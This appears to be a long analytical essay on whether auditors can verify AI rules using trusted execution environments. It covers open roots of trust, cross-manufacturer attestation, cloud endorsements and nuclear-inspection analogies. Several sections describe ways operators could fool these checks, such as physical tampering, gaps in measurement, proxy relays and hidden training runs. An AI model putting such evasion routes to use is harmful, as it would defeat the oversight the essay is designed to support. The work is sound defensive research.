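- **ASPEED's AST2700** manages a server remotely, for instance by restarting it or updating its firmware. ServeTheHome reports that it includes Caliptra.
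- **Axiado's control units** are security processors for servers. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 in them as an option.
- **Microsoft's Azure servers** use Caliptra somewhere in their security hardware, according to slides by Microsoft (2025). Briefly's *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown* describes a module with Caliptra 2.0 as standard in Azure's 2025 fleet. Such a module can check the firmware of other components without being inside the CPU or GPU.

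Adoption of Caliptra may spread further, since large cloud companies can insist on it. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, which drew on conversations with engineers in the project's early days, reported that Microsoft and Google would probably require it in every computing, networking and storage chip they bought for their data centres. For now, an auditor would have to ask the manufacturer about each chip.

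### An open block inside a closed processor

If Nvidia put Caliptra into a GPU, an auditor could read the code that creates the chip's identity and signs its measurements, which would be an improvement on a closed root of trust. But Caliptra would not keep the operator out of the GPU's memory, because other circuits do that.

The auditor might not even be able to rely on the measurements. In one arrangement that the CHIPS Alliance describes, Caliptra and the manufacturer's own root of trust start at the same time, and the manufacturer's circuits send measurements to Caliptra, which records them as received. If these closed circuits sent the hash of approved firmware while running something else, Caliptra would put a valid signature on the false hash. Version 2.0 offers a better arrangement, in which Caliptra itself loads the firmware for the microcontroller that runs the manufacturer's code.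 The auditor can rely on this only if the manufacturer has chosen it and the auditor knows that.

Even with accurate measurements, the processor could fail to isolate its virtual machines. If AMD added Caliptra to a server processor but published no other designs, the circuits that check the table of memory pages and encrypt the memory would remain closed. A mistake in either could expose a virtual machine while Caliptra correctly reported that the firmware was the approved version. Caliptra could still fix one weakness of AMD's reports by supplying a hash of the firmware, which the reports identify only by version number.

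The difference in size shows how much would stay hidden. Bryankel says that the complete Caliptra subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates. Counting four transistors for each gate, a common rule of thumb, gives

1,640,145 × 4 ≈ 6.6 million transistors

or less than one ten-thousandth of the 80 billion on an H100. Most of an H100 does arithmetic rather than enforcing security, so an auditor wouldn't need to read all of it. But isolation depends on circuits in many places, including the memory controllers, the caches and the connections to other devices, and a hidden path from any of them could leak data.

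Keystone is meant to make the isolation mechanism itself open to inspection. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it as a framework for building enclaves on processors that use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can implement without a licence. A small open-source program called the security monitor runs with the processor's highest privileges. It configures the hardware to limit which regions of memory each program may use, and switches those permissions whenever the processor enters or leaves an enclave. The operating system can't change them. Outsiders can read this whole mechanism if the processor's design is open too. However, Keystone also runs on closed RISC-V processors, where outsiders have to trust the circuits that enforce the permissions.

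Keystone is much further from use in AI data centres than Caliptra is. *Trusted Camera Attestation on Open Hardware*, a forum proposal for a tamper-resistant camera, is presented as a pathway to production-ready open TEEs. It would supply several missing pieces, including a controller that stops attached devices from bypassing an enclave's memory protection. An AI server would need similar protection for its GPUs. The proposal also promises attestation without a manufacturer or certificate authority, by comparing an enclave's measurement with the published code. This is too optimistic, because the verifier still needs a reason to believe that a real Keystone machine signed the report.

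A British project has gone further with an open enclave for large chips. In *The COSMIC Project Aims to Deliver a CHERI-Powered Open Source Secure Enclave*, Halfacree describes the three-year, government-backed effort, which aims to give chip designers a finished design by 2028. The enclave uses CHERI, which makes the hardware check that each piece of code accesses only the memory it has permission to use. A version described in lowRISC's *A Linux-capable secure enclave chip design with CHERI* can already start Linux, but only on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers use to test circuits before manufacturing them. The enclave would also sit inside a larger chip whose other circuits might be closed.

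### From published code to silicon

Chips have no equivalent of a reproducible build. The circuit description leaves thousands of choices to the design tools, such as which gates to use and where to put them, so two companies can start with the same description and get very different layouts. The finished silicon also has no hash that an auditor can read.

Publishing the layout would help, since inspectors could compare it with images of the chip. With only the circuit description, they could in principle photograph every gate and wire, reconstruct the circuit and prove that it behaves as described, but this would be far harder than comparing two sets of shapes. *Trustless TEE update. August 24*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, says that many supposedly open projects release only the circuit description. It slightly overstates the problem by adding that this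 description "cannot be cross-checked with the actual chip".

A company usually can't publish its chip's layout, because parts of it belong to someone else. The foundry supplies detailed rules for what its equipment can print, along with standard cells and memory blocks, and customers sign secrecy agreements to get them. Some foundries have released this material for older processes, such as SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, but not for those used to make advanced AI chips. In May 2026, GlobalPlatform launched Pavona, a collection of open security designs that includes a root of trust made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process (GlobalPlatform, 2026). An open design can therefore be manufactured with an advanced process, though the project presumably doesn't publish the foundry's secrets.

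Some parts of a chip can't come from a shared circuit design. Caliptra's published core needs memory, fuses and a source of electrical noise for generating random numbers. These depend on the foundry's process, so the company that builds the chip has to supply them. The noise source is especially sensitive, because a rigged one would let its maker guess the chip's keys.

The company that builds the chip also certifies its identity. CHIPS Alliance (2026) expects Caliptra to adopt the Open Compute Project's specification for adding an organisation's own certificates. At an October conference, Microsoft speakers were also scheduled to present a way for a chip to generate a new identity from its internal secrets without revealing them. A new identity could limit the damage if someone stole the old one. But anyone who learned the internal secrets at the factory might be able to calculate the new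 identity too, unless the chip had added its own randomness.

Project Sovereign aims to address the whole gap between design and silicon. According to Foresight Institute's *Sudo ML* (2026), Sudo ML and Quintus Kilbourn are building open chips whose users could confirm that each one runs as intended, without "blind trust in manufacturers or cloud providers". Gloria Z praises the project for setting out concretely what verifiable hardware would look like and how to get there. The project is still a proposal, so there is no evidence from it yet on how much the extra assurance would cost or whether the same methods could be used for an AI chip.

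### What can a mathematical proof show?

An open circuit description also lets outsiders use formal verification, which means proving that a design has a stated property. The proof covers every sequence of inputs that its assumptions allow, whereas an ordinary test tries only one.

Consider a chip that hides its secret seed before running any firmware that someone could update. The boot ROM sets a lock bit L to 1, and while L is 1, nothing can read the seed. Engineers want to prove that firmware can't unlock it. Suppose W is a signal that firmware can set to 0 or 1, and at each clock tick the circuit calculates

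next L = L OR W

OR outputs 1 if either input is 1, so once L is 1, its next value is also 1, whatever the firmware does with W. The same reasoning applies at every later tick. This argument covers infinitely many possible programs, which no amount of testing could do.

Real circuits are much larger. A block with 300 bits of storage can be in 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification software analyzes many states at once instead of listing each one, as in the example, but it can still run out of time or memory. Engineers may then settle for a proof that covers only, say, the first 100 clock ticks, which would miss a Trojan that activates on the 101st.

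In the lock example, even a complete proof that L stays at 1 doesn't show that the lock covers every route to the seed. Someone has to think of that second property and write it down. The proof also holds only if nobody resets the chip. If a reset clears L and an attacker can then run firmware before the boot ROM sets it again, the seed is exposed even though the proof is correct.

The proof assumes that each gate is a perfect logical device, but physical attacks can break that assumption. For example, a laser can flip a bit that the equation requires to stay at 1. The proof also doesn't show whether power use reveals the seed, unless engineers include that leakage in their model. It also wouldn't cover a charge-storing Trojan like A2, which a foundry would add later.

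Engineers can extend a proof about a chip's circuit description to its netlist of gates with equivalence checking, in which software proves that the two behave identically. This would expose a design tool that had secretly added a function, provided that the checking software had not been compromised. It can't cover fabrication, so the auditor still needs images of the silicon.

Despite these limits, formal verification suits governments that distrust each other. If a project publishes the circuits and the properties, each government can add its own properties and run the proof with its own software, rather than having to accept a reviewer's opinion.

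### Would rivals share a design?

Gloria Z is optimistic about open hardware because security-critical components that distrustful parties share tend to become public goods. Her examples are cryptographic algorithms, the Linux kernel and the software that secures the internet. Governments and companies that spy on each other use the same published encryption methods because each can examine them. Caliptra, a root of trust that AMD and Nvidia both work on despite competing in AI chips, is some evidence that the same could happen with hardware. Their cloud customers benefit from having one design to review instead of several.

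The comparison is limited because a government can compile Linux itself but needs an advanced foundry to make a modern chip, and very few exist. Shared cryptography has not ended suspicion, as China and Russia have their own national encryption standards but also use international ones.

Cost is another obstacle. Taking even a modest security chip to fabrication can cost more than $20 million. A company spending that much has good reason to use closed circuits that already work in millions of products, because a mistake in an untested open one could mean paying for fabrication again. Sharing the work lowers each company's bill, but the GlobalPlatform presentation warns that building a community to do so and agreeing on common practices is also expensive.

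Manufacturers also have more to lose from publishing the design of a whole processor than from publishing its root of trust. Customers don't choose a GPU for its method of checking firmware, so Nvidia gives up little by sharing that part. But the circuits that move data quickly between memory and the arithmetic units are a large part of what Nvidia sells, and they handle the data that a TEE has to protect.

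Publishing hardware designs wouldn't ensure that enough people review them. OpenTitan has had more than 275 contributors since 2019, a large number for open hardware, but around 2,000 people contribute to each new version of Linux. Few people can review both circuits and cryptography, and many of them work for chip companies. Serious mistakes can go unnoticed even in well-known open code. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, which protected much of the web's traffic, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. AI tools may make up for some of the shortage of reviewers, as they did in Google's review of TDX.

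Getting an open design into the chips that run AI may take the longest. OpenTitan took six years to reach production fabrication, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), and another year to go on sale. Its second generation was still on an engineering roadmap in July 2026. A server processor or GPU with open isolation circuits would be a much bigger project, and nobody has announced one for AI data centres. Even if a manufacturer released one, data centres would keep using the closed chips they already have until their owners replaced them.

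## Can trust be shared so that no single manufacturer decides?

Even with closed chips, an auditor could prevent any company from deceiving it alone. It might require matching results from two manufacturers' chips, or ask someone else to vouch for each machine. It could also build part of the checking equipment together with the state it is checking, as nuclear inspectors have done.

### Two manufacturers that have to agree

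One manufacturer can check another only if both attest to the same fact. The processor and the GPU in a single server attest to different facts.

Suppose an AI company has promised to log every request to its model. An auditor could require each request to pass through two machines, one with an AMD processor and one with an Intel processor, that run the same logging program in confidential virtual machines. Each machine signs its own log, and the two logs should match. Someone with AMD's keys could forge the AMD machine's reports and delete entries from its log, but the Intel machine's log would still contain those entries.

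How much this helps depends on whether the two manufacturers would fail for the same reason. Assume, purely for illustration, a 5% chance that someone has compromised any given manufacturer. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now assume that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a single cause that would affect both companies, such as a secret order from a government with power over each. The other 3 points come from separate causes. When the shared cause is absent, which is 98% of the time, each manufacturer has a 3.06% chance of being compromised (0.98 × 3.06% makes up the missing 3 points). The chance that both are compromised is then

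0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

This is more than eight times the independent figure. Adding a third manufacturer would hardly improve it, because the shared cause would affect that manufacturer too.

| Manufacturers used | All compromised, if independent | All compromised, with the shared cause | At least one compromised, if independent | At least one compromised, with the shared cause |
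|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 10.7% |

Falsifying the log requires compromising every manufacturer, but compromising either machine is enough to read users' requests, because both machines see them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* similarly argues that each additional operator makes cheating easier to detect but secrets harder to keep. Multi-party computation, a family of methods that split data so that no single machine holds all of it, can remove this conflict, but it adds network traffic and slows the work down. The slowdown would probably make it impractical for a large AI model.

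Requiring the logs to agree also lets any manufacturer embarrass an honest operator by making its own machine disagree. When the logs differ, the auditor knows that one of them is wrong, but not which. A mismatch should therefore lead to an inspection rather than a penalty.

The method is harder to apply to the AI model itself. An auditor could run the same request on GPUs from two companies and compare the answers, but different chips add up long lists of numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. The answers could differ even if both GPUs ran the request correctly, so the auditor would have to allow some difference, and a cheat could try to stay within it. Another difficulty is that Nvidia's is the only TEE for GPUs in wide use.

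### What today's chips have in common

TEE.fail has already exploited the most worrying shared cause of failure, a weakness common to Intel's and AMD's memory encryption. If the operator is the likely attacker, adding an AMD machine to an Intel one mostly makes the operator use the same attack equipment twice. On AMD's chips, the attack extracted only keys belonging to software in a confidential virtual machine, but that might be enough to defeat the two-log scheme, because the logging program signs with such a key.

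AMD and Nvidia also share a foundry, TSMC. Intel makes the processor cores of its current Xeon server chips in its own factories, so an AMD processor and an Intel processor would be a better pair in this respect.

Licensed circuit blocks seem to be less of a problem now, at least in the parts that handle keys. AMD built its secure processor around a core from Arm, while Nvidia uses its own RISC-V cores. This could change if Caliptra spreads. A root of trust shared by AMD and Nvidia would get more review than two private ones, but any mistake the reviewers missed would be in both companies' chips. The manufacturers also buy design software from the same few suppliers, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, so one sabotaged tool could affect all of their chips.

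AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns of national security letters, with which the US government can demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. It says over 11,000 were issued in 2023 and speculates that one could force a manufacturer to hand over a processor's signing keys. That seems doubtful, because the laws behind these letters cover records such as customers' names and billing data. But the US government could pressure all three companies in other ways, so a Chinese auditor may trust two American signatures little more than one.

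An American chip and a Chinese one would make a much better pair for a treaty. If Nvidia and Huawei both had to attest to the same fact, a forger would need help from both companies, which answer to rival governments. The chips would also mostly come from different foundries, since China's SMIC makes most of Huawei's AI chips. But neither government would want the other's chips handling its companies' secrets. The United States has spent years removing Huawei's equipment from its telephone networks, and would hardly put Huawei processors in front of its best AI models.

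### Who will vouch for the machine?

TEE.fail showed that a chip's security depends heavily on who has physical access to it, but an attestation report from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a server in an attacker's possession. One response is to have a second party endorse the machine.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's *Mind the Gap* uses the term "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that a confidential workload is running on hardware in a known provider's facilities. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, made up mostly of blockchain companies, uses the same name for a scheme in which human witnesses check that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control. The alliance records the processor's hardware identifier in a database it maintains. According to *Proof of Cloud*, a promotional page by iExec, a member, a group of independent members must all sign off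 on a machine. zkVerify (2025), another member, describes the aim as a shared public registry of hardware identities.

This is the closest existing model for an inspectorate that keeps an approved list of machines, but it is slow because someone has to check every processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the alliance has planned two further levels, one using cryptographic evidence and the other continuous monitoring, but has put neither into operation. The public could not yet search the registry.

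Intel's version is the platform ownership endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a longer companion to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's paper, explains how it works:

1. Each processor has a permanent registration number. The cloud company records the numbers of the processors it buys.
2. When the server first starts, it generates a second identifier, the platform instance identity (PIID). Intel signs a manifest that links the PIID to the processors inside.
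3. The cloud company checks the manifest against its inventory, then signs an endorsement of the PIID.
4. Every attestation report from the server contains the PIID. The auditor accepts a report only if it also has a valid endorsement for that PIID.

A server in a basement can produce a genuine attestation report, but no cloud company will have endorsed its PIID. If a cloud company sells a server it has endorsed, it should first do a factory reset, which makes the old endorsement useless.

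*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by three Intel engineers, lets owners, cloud companies and fleet managers sign the endorsements instead of Intel. The signer need not be the owner, and each auditor decides which signers to trust. The engineers have in mind a cloud company or a service acting for the owner, but nothing in the format seems to prevent a treaty body from signing endorsements for machines its own inspectors have visited. *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025), a draft that has since expired, proposed something similar for network equipment. A router cannot detect which cabinet it is in or which electrical circuit it is on, so a human auditor may have to look and sign a statement.

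An endorsement can remain valid after it stops being accurate. If someone steals an endorsed server, or a dishonest provider secretly moves it, the server keeps its PIID and its attestation reports still pass. Bronk and colleagues include no way to revoke a single endorsement within the format, and Intel's software makes endorsements last five years unless the signer chooses a shorter period. Bronk and colleagues recommend keeping the period short. A computer could easily sign a fresh endorsement for each of 10,000 servers every day, but the signatures would provide little assurance unless someone had also confirmed that the servers were still there.

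Tools for POE are only starting to appear. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a program that extracts the identifiers from manifests, certificates and attestation reports. Nobody has announced an equivalent scheme for AMD's SEV-SNP.

### Binding a report to the cloud company's own hardware

POE depends heavily on Intel, because anyone with Intel's copy of a processor's certification key could forge a report containing the PIID of an endorsed server, and the endorsement would match. An auditor using POE would have to trust the cloud company as well as Intel.

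*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, data centre execution assurance (DCEA), which takes evidence from a second device. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that records hashes of the software loaded during start-up and signs them with its own key. Cloud companies also provide virtual TPMs, which are software versions of the chip. In DCEA, the cloud company certifies the TPM's identity, while Intel certifies the processor's.

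The auditor sends both devices a fresh nonce and gets a signed statement from each. The statements share some start-up measurements, so the auditor can check that they agree. The confidential virtual machine also puts a hash of the TPM's public signing key into its TDX report, which links the two statements. On a bare-metal server, where the customer also controls the hypervisor, the TPM releases its signing key only if the server started with approved software.

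These links are meant to stop a proxy attack, in which the operator runs the protected software on a machine at home and forwards the auditor's TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. The home machine's report should contain the hash of a different TPM key. If the operator relays everything, the extra delay may reveal the relay, as Flashbots explains.

DCEA partly shares trust, because someone who could forge Intel's signature would still need matching evidence from a TPM that the cloud company had certified. On bare-metal servers, though, the TPM evidence is not fully independent of Intel, because the design relies on Intel's Trusted Execution Technology to measure the hypervisor and pass the result to the TPM. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also assume that the processor, the TPM and their supply chains are sound, which a suspicious government would dispute.

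Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's chips do not yet fit the design, because SEV-SNP measures the virtual machine only at launch and lacks registers for recording what the machine loads later. Cloud companies would have to give customers access to the TPM, and Flashbots thinks some will be reluctant because this adds work and may expose details of their systems.

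All of these schemes except the witnesses rely on the cloud company to guard its machines and sign honest statements about them. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" that would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking a customer. They add that if the cloud company's part of the evidence fails, the auditor still has an ordinary attestation report and is no worse off than before. That is true as long as the auditor hasn't cancelled inspections because of the cloud company's endorsement.

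Blockchain networks, whose members often don't know each other, have already had to choose whom to trust. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response to TEE.fail and the related WireTap attack either already restricted who could join or began to do so. One of them, Secret Network, admits machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure automatically because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Other machines need an approved listing or a vote.

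Microsoft is a reasonable neutral party between strangers trading cryptocurrency, but the big cloud companies are a much less obvious choice for AI rules because they have a stake in AI. Microsoft and Google develop AI models, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A domestic regulator could at least punish a cloud company for a false endorsement. A treaty partner would be relying on a company in the country it was inspecting, so it would want its own inspectors to make the endorsements.

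### How nuclear inspectors use equipment that neither side trusts

Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Suppose a state has agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead before it is dismantled. They could measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the design. The inspected state, called the host, must therefore check that the measuring equipment leaks nothing secret, which specialists call certification. The inspectors must check that the equipment gives accurate results, which is called authentication.

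These requirements conflict. The inspectors may suspect that equipment supplied by the host always shows a pass, while the host may suspect that equipment supplied by the inspectors records the secret data. Whoever handled the equipment last also had a chance to alter it.

The usual answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only the result, typically as a green or red light. A TEE does much the same job for an AI company, since it handles the secret model and releases only a hash and a few settings. Unlike an information barrier, however, the TEE was built by one manufacturer alone.

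The United Kingdom and Norway began working on the nuclear version together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Britain from revealing how to make one, so both had reason to ensure that the information barrier leaked no design details. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norway played Torland, an imaginary nuclear state, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania. A cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium. Engineers from both countries designed the barrier and kept it simple and inexpensive, so that each side could understand every part and take spare units apart.

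Joint design does not guarantee that the unit the inspectors use matches the design. They cannot take that unit home afterwards, because its memory might contain secrets, but they can choose it at random. Suppose the host supplies ten units that should be identical, and the inspectors use one and dismantle the other nine in their laboratory. A host that altered two or more would be caught, because the inspectors would dismantle at least one of them. A host that altered only one would have a 10% chance of escaping detection. As with destroying a sample of AI chips, this works only if the laboratory can recognise an altered unit.

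*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that was used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, and its features are about 8 micrometres wide, which is large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole chip and reconstructed its circuit. A backdoor in the original design is also very unlikely, because nobody designing a cheap processor in 1975 could have expected it to be used to inspect warheads decades later.

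### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser had earlier worked with Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston on a method that avoids collecting the secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in Nature in 2014, describes a physical version of the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

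The inspectors first need a reference warhead that they believe is real, for example one picked at random from a deployed missile. To test whether another object is identical to it, they place a neutron source on one side of the object and an array of detectors on the other. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the material in their path, so the pattern of counts would reveal the design.

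To hide the pattern, the host secretly loads each detector with a count beforehand. Suppose 300 neutrons should reach a certain detector through a real warhead. The host preloads it with 700, so after the test it reads

700 + 300 = 1,000

The host chooses the other preloads so that every detector should also end at about 1,000. If the object is genuine, they all do, and the inspectors learn nothing about its design. If it is a fake that lets 450 neutrons through at that point, the detector reads 1,150, which is too far from 1,000 to be chance. The random variation in the final count also reveals nothing about the design, provided the host gives the preloads the right amount of random variation.

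The host could cheat by loading 550 instead, so that the fake also gave 1,000. The protocol therefore makes the host prepare two sets of detectors that should be interchangeable, and the inspectors choose which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object. A set prepared for the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where it would read 850 instead of 1,000. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the host's chance of never being caught is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The researchers suggested detectors in which each neutron leaves a visible bubble, which would leave no electronics to sabotage. A team including Glaser and Goldston later tested the idea on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes.

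### What would work for an AI chip?

The 6502 approach does not scale to AI chips. An H100 has about 23 million times as many transistors as a 6502, and they are too small to see with an ordinary microscope. The argument from age also fails, because a TEE's designers know from the start that people will rely on it against a powerful adversary, so an intelligence agency has had good reason to take an interest.

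Two rival countries could not realistically build an AI chip together. Each would need to understand a design that took thousands of engineers years to produce, and both would depend on a foundry such as TSMC. Joint development would also defeat American export controls, which are partly meant to keep such chips from China and which the US government cares about a great deal.

Random choice also works for picking which AI servers and chips to examine. But the nuclear engineers had agreed on the design before making ten copies of it, while nobody outside the manufacturer has agreed on the design of a closed AI chip.

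The warhead protocol is less useful because it compares fixed objects. In principle, a similar method might show that a data centre's chip matched a reference chip without revealing the layout. Nobody has demonstrated this, and the comparison would have to detect differences of a few nanometres. Even a perfect match would not show that the reference chip could be trusted. An auditor of AI also wants to know what the chip has done over the past three months, which no single measurement of the silicon could show. The cryptographic proofs that inspired the protocol do apply to computations, but they don't need a TEE.

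### A small device that both sides build

The nuclear methods suit a separate device much better. The auditor could attach a simple box to the cables between servers instead of trusting the GPU's own reports. The box would record the amount of data that passed and a hash of it, then sign the record. Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor would do much more, so it would have to be faster and more complex.

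A 6502 is too slow even for the simple box. H100 servers commonly have a network link of 400 gigabits, or 50 billion bytes, a second for each GPU. A 6502 runs at about a million clock ticks a second, so even if it could process a byte on every tick, a single link would need about 50,000 of them. Processors this old would be fast enough to monitor a seal, read an electricity meter or record when a cabinet door opened.

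A 90-nanometre chip might be modern enough to be useful and old enough for inspectors to check against its layout. The Bochum team, which compared research chips with their design files, missed alterations only on the 28-nanometre chip. Processors from the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004, had more than 100 million transistors. That is ample room for a root of trust the size of Caliptra, which has 6.6 million, and for circuits that hash network traffic. The design would still have to avoid cells that look alike, and the device would need testing to see whether it could keep up with the fastest links.

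Both the United States and China have foundries that can make chips of this age. Each could manufacture its own copy from the same published layout, and both copies could connect to the same cable and sign the same measurements. Each government might know the keys in its own chip, but it could not forge signatures from the other's. This version of the two-manufacturer arrangement removes most of the shared causes of failure. The main ones left are the common design, which both sides would have reviewed, and the cable tap that feeds both chips.

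The host would also need to know that the other side's chip was not leaking secrets. It could limit how much the chip can send. A limit of one kilobyte a day would allow 365 kilobytes a year, less than a millionth of a model whose weights take up a terabyte. But an encryption key is only 32 bytes, so the host should keep its keys out of the chip's reach. It should also ban random numbers in the signatures, since a dishonest chip could hide data in them.

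The device would be in the host's building most of the time, where someone could attack the rival's chip with laboratory equipment. Seals would help, as would having inspectors swap the devices at random and take the old ones home to dissect. This is expensive if every cable needs a pair, but far cheaper than dissecting GPUs.

Such a device would be most useful for enforcing limits on training. A server with eight H100s would need about a century to reach the EU's threshold by itself, so anyone training a model that large has to connect many servers and send traffic over the cables between them. The device would be much less useful for checking which model a company is running. One server can hold a large model and answer users' questions by itself, so a device on its cable would record only that questions went in and answers came out.

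## Is trust in the manufacturer the central weakness?

In an essay, Gloria Z calls hardware auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs to check compliance with AI rules. The essay came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to restrict AI development, but the opinion is the author's own.

The argument is that an auditor relies on the chip for evidence about everything else on the machine, so anyone who can forge the chip's signature can forge the evidence about the software, the model and the usage log. An auditor can read the software and post a guard at the building, but neither step would show whether Nvidia kept a copy of a signing key. Gloria Z writes that without auditable hardware, attestation has "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors".

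This shows that the auditor needs an honest manufacturer, but not that the manufacturer is the most likely point of failure or that an honest one would be enough. Even if AMD, Intel and Nvidia had opened every design, and every government was satisfied that nobody had copied a key, an operator could still tamper with the chip, exploit a setting that the measurement leaves out, run approved software that breaks the rule, or do undeclared work.

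### Cheating with an honest chip

TEE.fail showed that a state can tamper with its own Intel servers to get false reports from them, cheaply and without Intel's help. On today's server processors, this is easier than persuading the manufacturer, and an auditor should worry about it first. Gloria Z agrees that tampering is a serious problem under a treaty but considers it fixable, because better chips and years of testing could make such attacks much harder. That seems right in the long run, although only the manufacturers can make the better chips.

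WhatsApp provides the best-documented case of incomplete measurement. It encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Meta wanted to offer AI summaries of those messages, so it built a service called Private Processing, which handles them in TEEs on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, eight of them high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several that would have left the attestation looking valid:

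- **Start-up settings.** The system read a file of settings after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have added a setting that loads extra code into a program, and that code could have copied every message to another server. The measurement would have stayed the same.
- **The list of devices.** A virtual machine gets a description of its hardware from outside, and the measurement didn't cover this either. A dishonest hypervisor could have invented a device with permission to read and write protected memory.
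- **The firmware version.** WhatsApp accepted the version number in the attestation report, but an attacker who controlled old, flawed firmware could make it claim a newer number. AMD's certificate for the signing key also gives the version, and the firmware can't change that, so Meta switched to checking the certificate.
- **Freshness.** The report contained no nonce. Someone who broke into one machine once could have kept its report and encryption keys and impersonated Meta's servers indefinitely.

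WhatsApp also didn't check that the processor was one of Meta's, so an attacker could have used any compromised chip of the right type, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. At first, nothing checked the GPUs. Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch, partly fixed four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones unfixed.

Opening AMD's designs would not have prevented any of these mistakes. Trail of Bits doesn't consider them fundamental flaws in TEEs, but expects other companies to repeat them. An AI company that wanted to fool an auditor could leave such a gap deliberately and later call it an oversight. But a competent team can find the gap by reading the software, and the auditor can refuse to approve the software until the company closes it.

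A model's hash can be incomplete in the same way. To save memory, companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits as they load it. If the software checks the hash before the rounding, an operator could change the model by altering the rounding step, and the hash would still match. Gloria Z warns that a bad scheme could let two very different models share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

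Even a complete measurement only identifies the software, which may not do what the rule requires. In Gloria Z's example, someone runs an AI assistant in one of Amazon's TEEs. The attestation correctly confirms that the right program is running, but the program sends every prompt to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs. A safety filter could similarly pass its hardest requests to another server that has no filter.

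Software is arguably harder to audit than hardware. Chip designers can't easily correct circuits after fabrication, so they have a strong reason to keep them simple. The Linux kernel is huge and changes constantly, and one flaw in it could let an intruder turn off the checks that the chip measured at launch. Companies can reduce this risk by removing everything the service doesn't need, such as remote logins and tools for installing programs. Still, auditors can read Linux's code, unlike the firmware of an H100.

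### Work that nobody declares

Undeclared computation is the hardest of these problems, because it can happen even when every attestation report is genuine. Each report describes only one virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second one with a different model and no safeguards, and TEEs are designed to isolate the two from each other.

Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and secretly uses 1% of them for training:

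100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The total of 10²⁴ operations is the stricter limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Gloria Z, who proposed the example, rounds the answer to about 100 days. A rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second is close to an H100's maximum. In training, an H100 reaches roughly 4 × 10¹⁴, and at that rate the run would take about 290 days. The company could therefore still break the treaty within a year while 99% of its GPUs did approved work.

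This is only a tenth of the EU's threshold, but smaller training runs may matter more than they used to. Ansari suggests that a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation for each answer, for example by making many attempts.

A counter inside the chip could expose the hidden work, but it would make trust in the manufacturer more important. It also wouldn't help with a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. A reader raised the problem of unknown data centres as an objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft plan for checking AI treaties. The reply was that the problem is very important, but its solutions are more political than technical.

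Even Gloria Z, whose essay argues for hardware auditability, doesn't treat it as the only unsolved problem. The essay groups undeclared computation with the manufacturer's keys as problems for which nobody has a settled design.

### What can money fix?

Better engineering can fix incomplete measurements and faulty software. Dealing with tampering and hidden computation also requires someone who is allowed to enter a building, and whether an auditor can get that permission depends on the setting.

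| Weakness | Cloud customer | Domestic regulator | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer could forge reports | The manufacturer's reputation is usually enough | Legal powers help, unless the manufacturer is foreign | They need access to designs and factories, or evidence that uses no manufacturer key |
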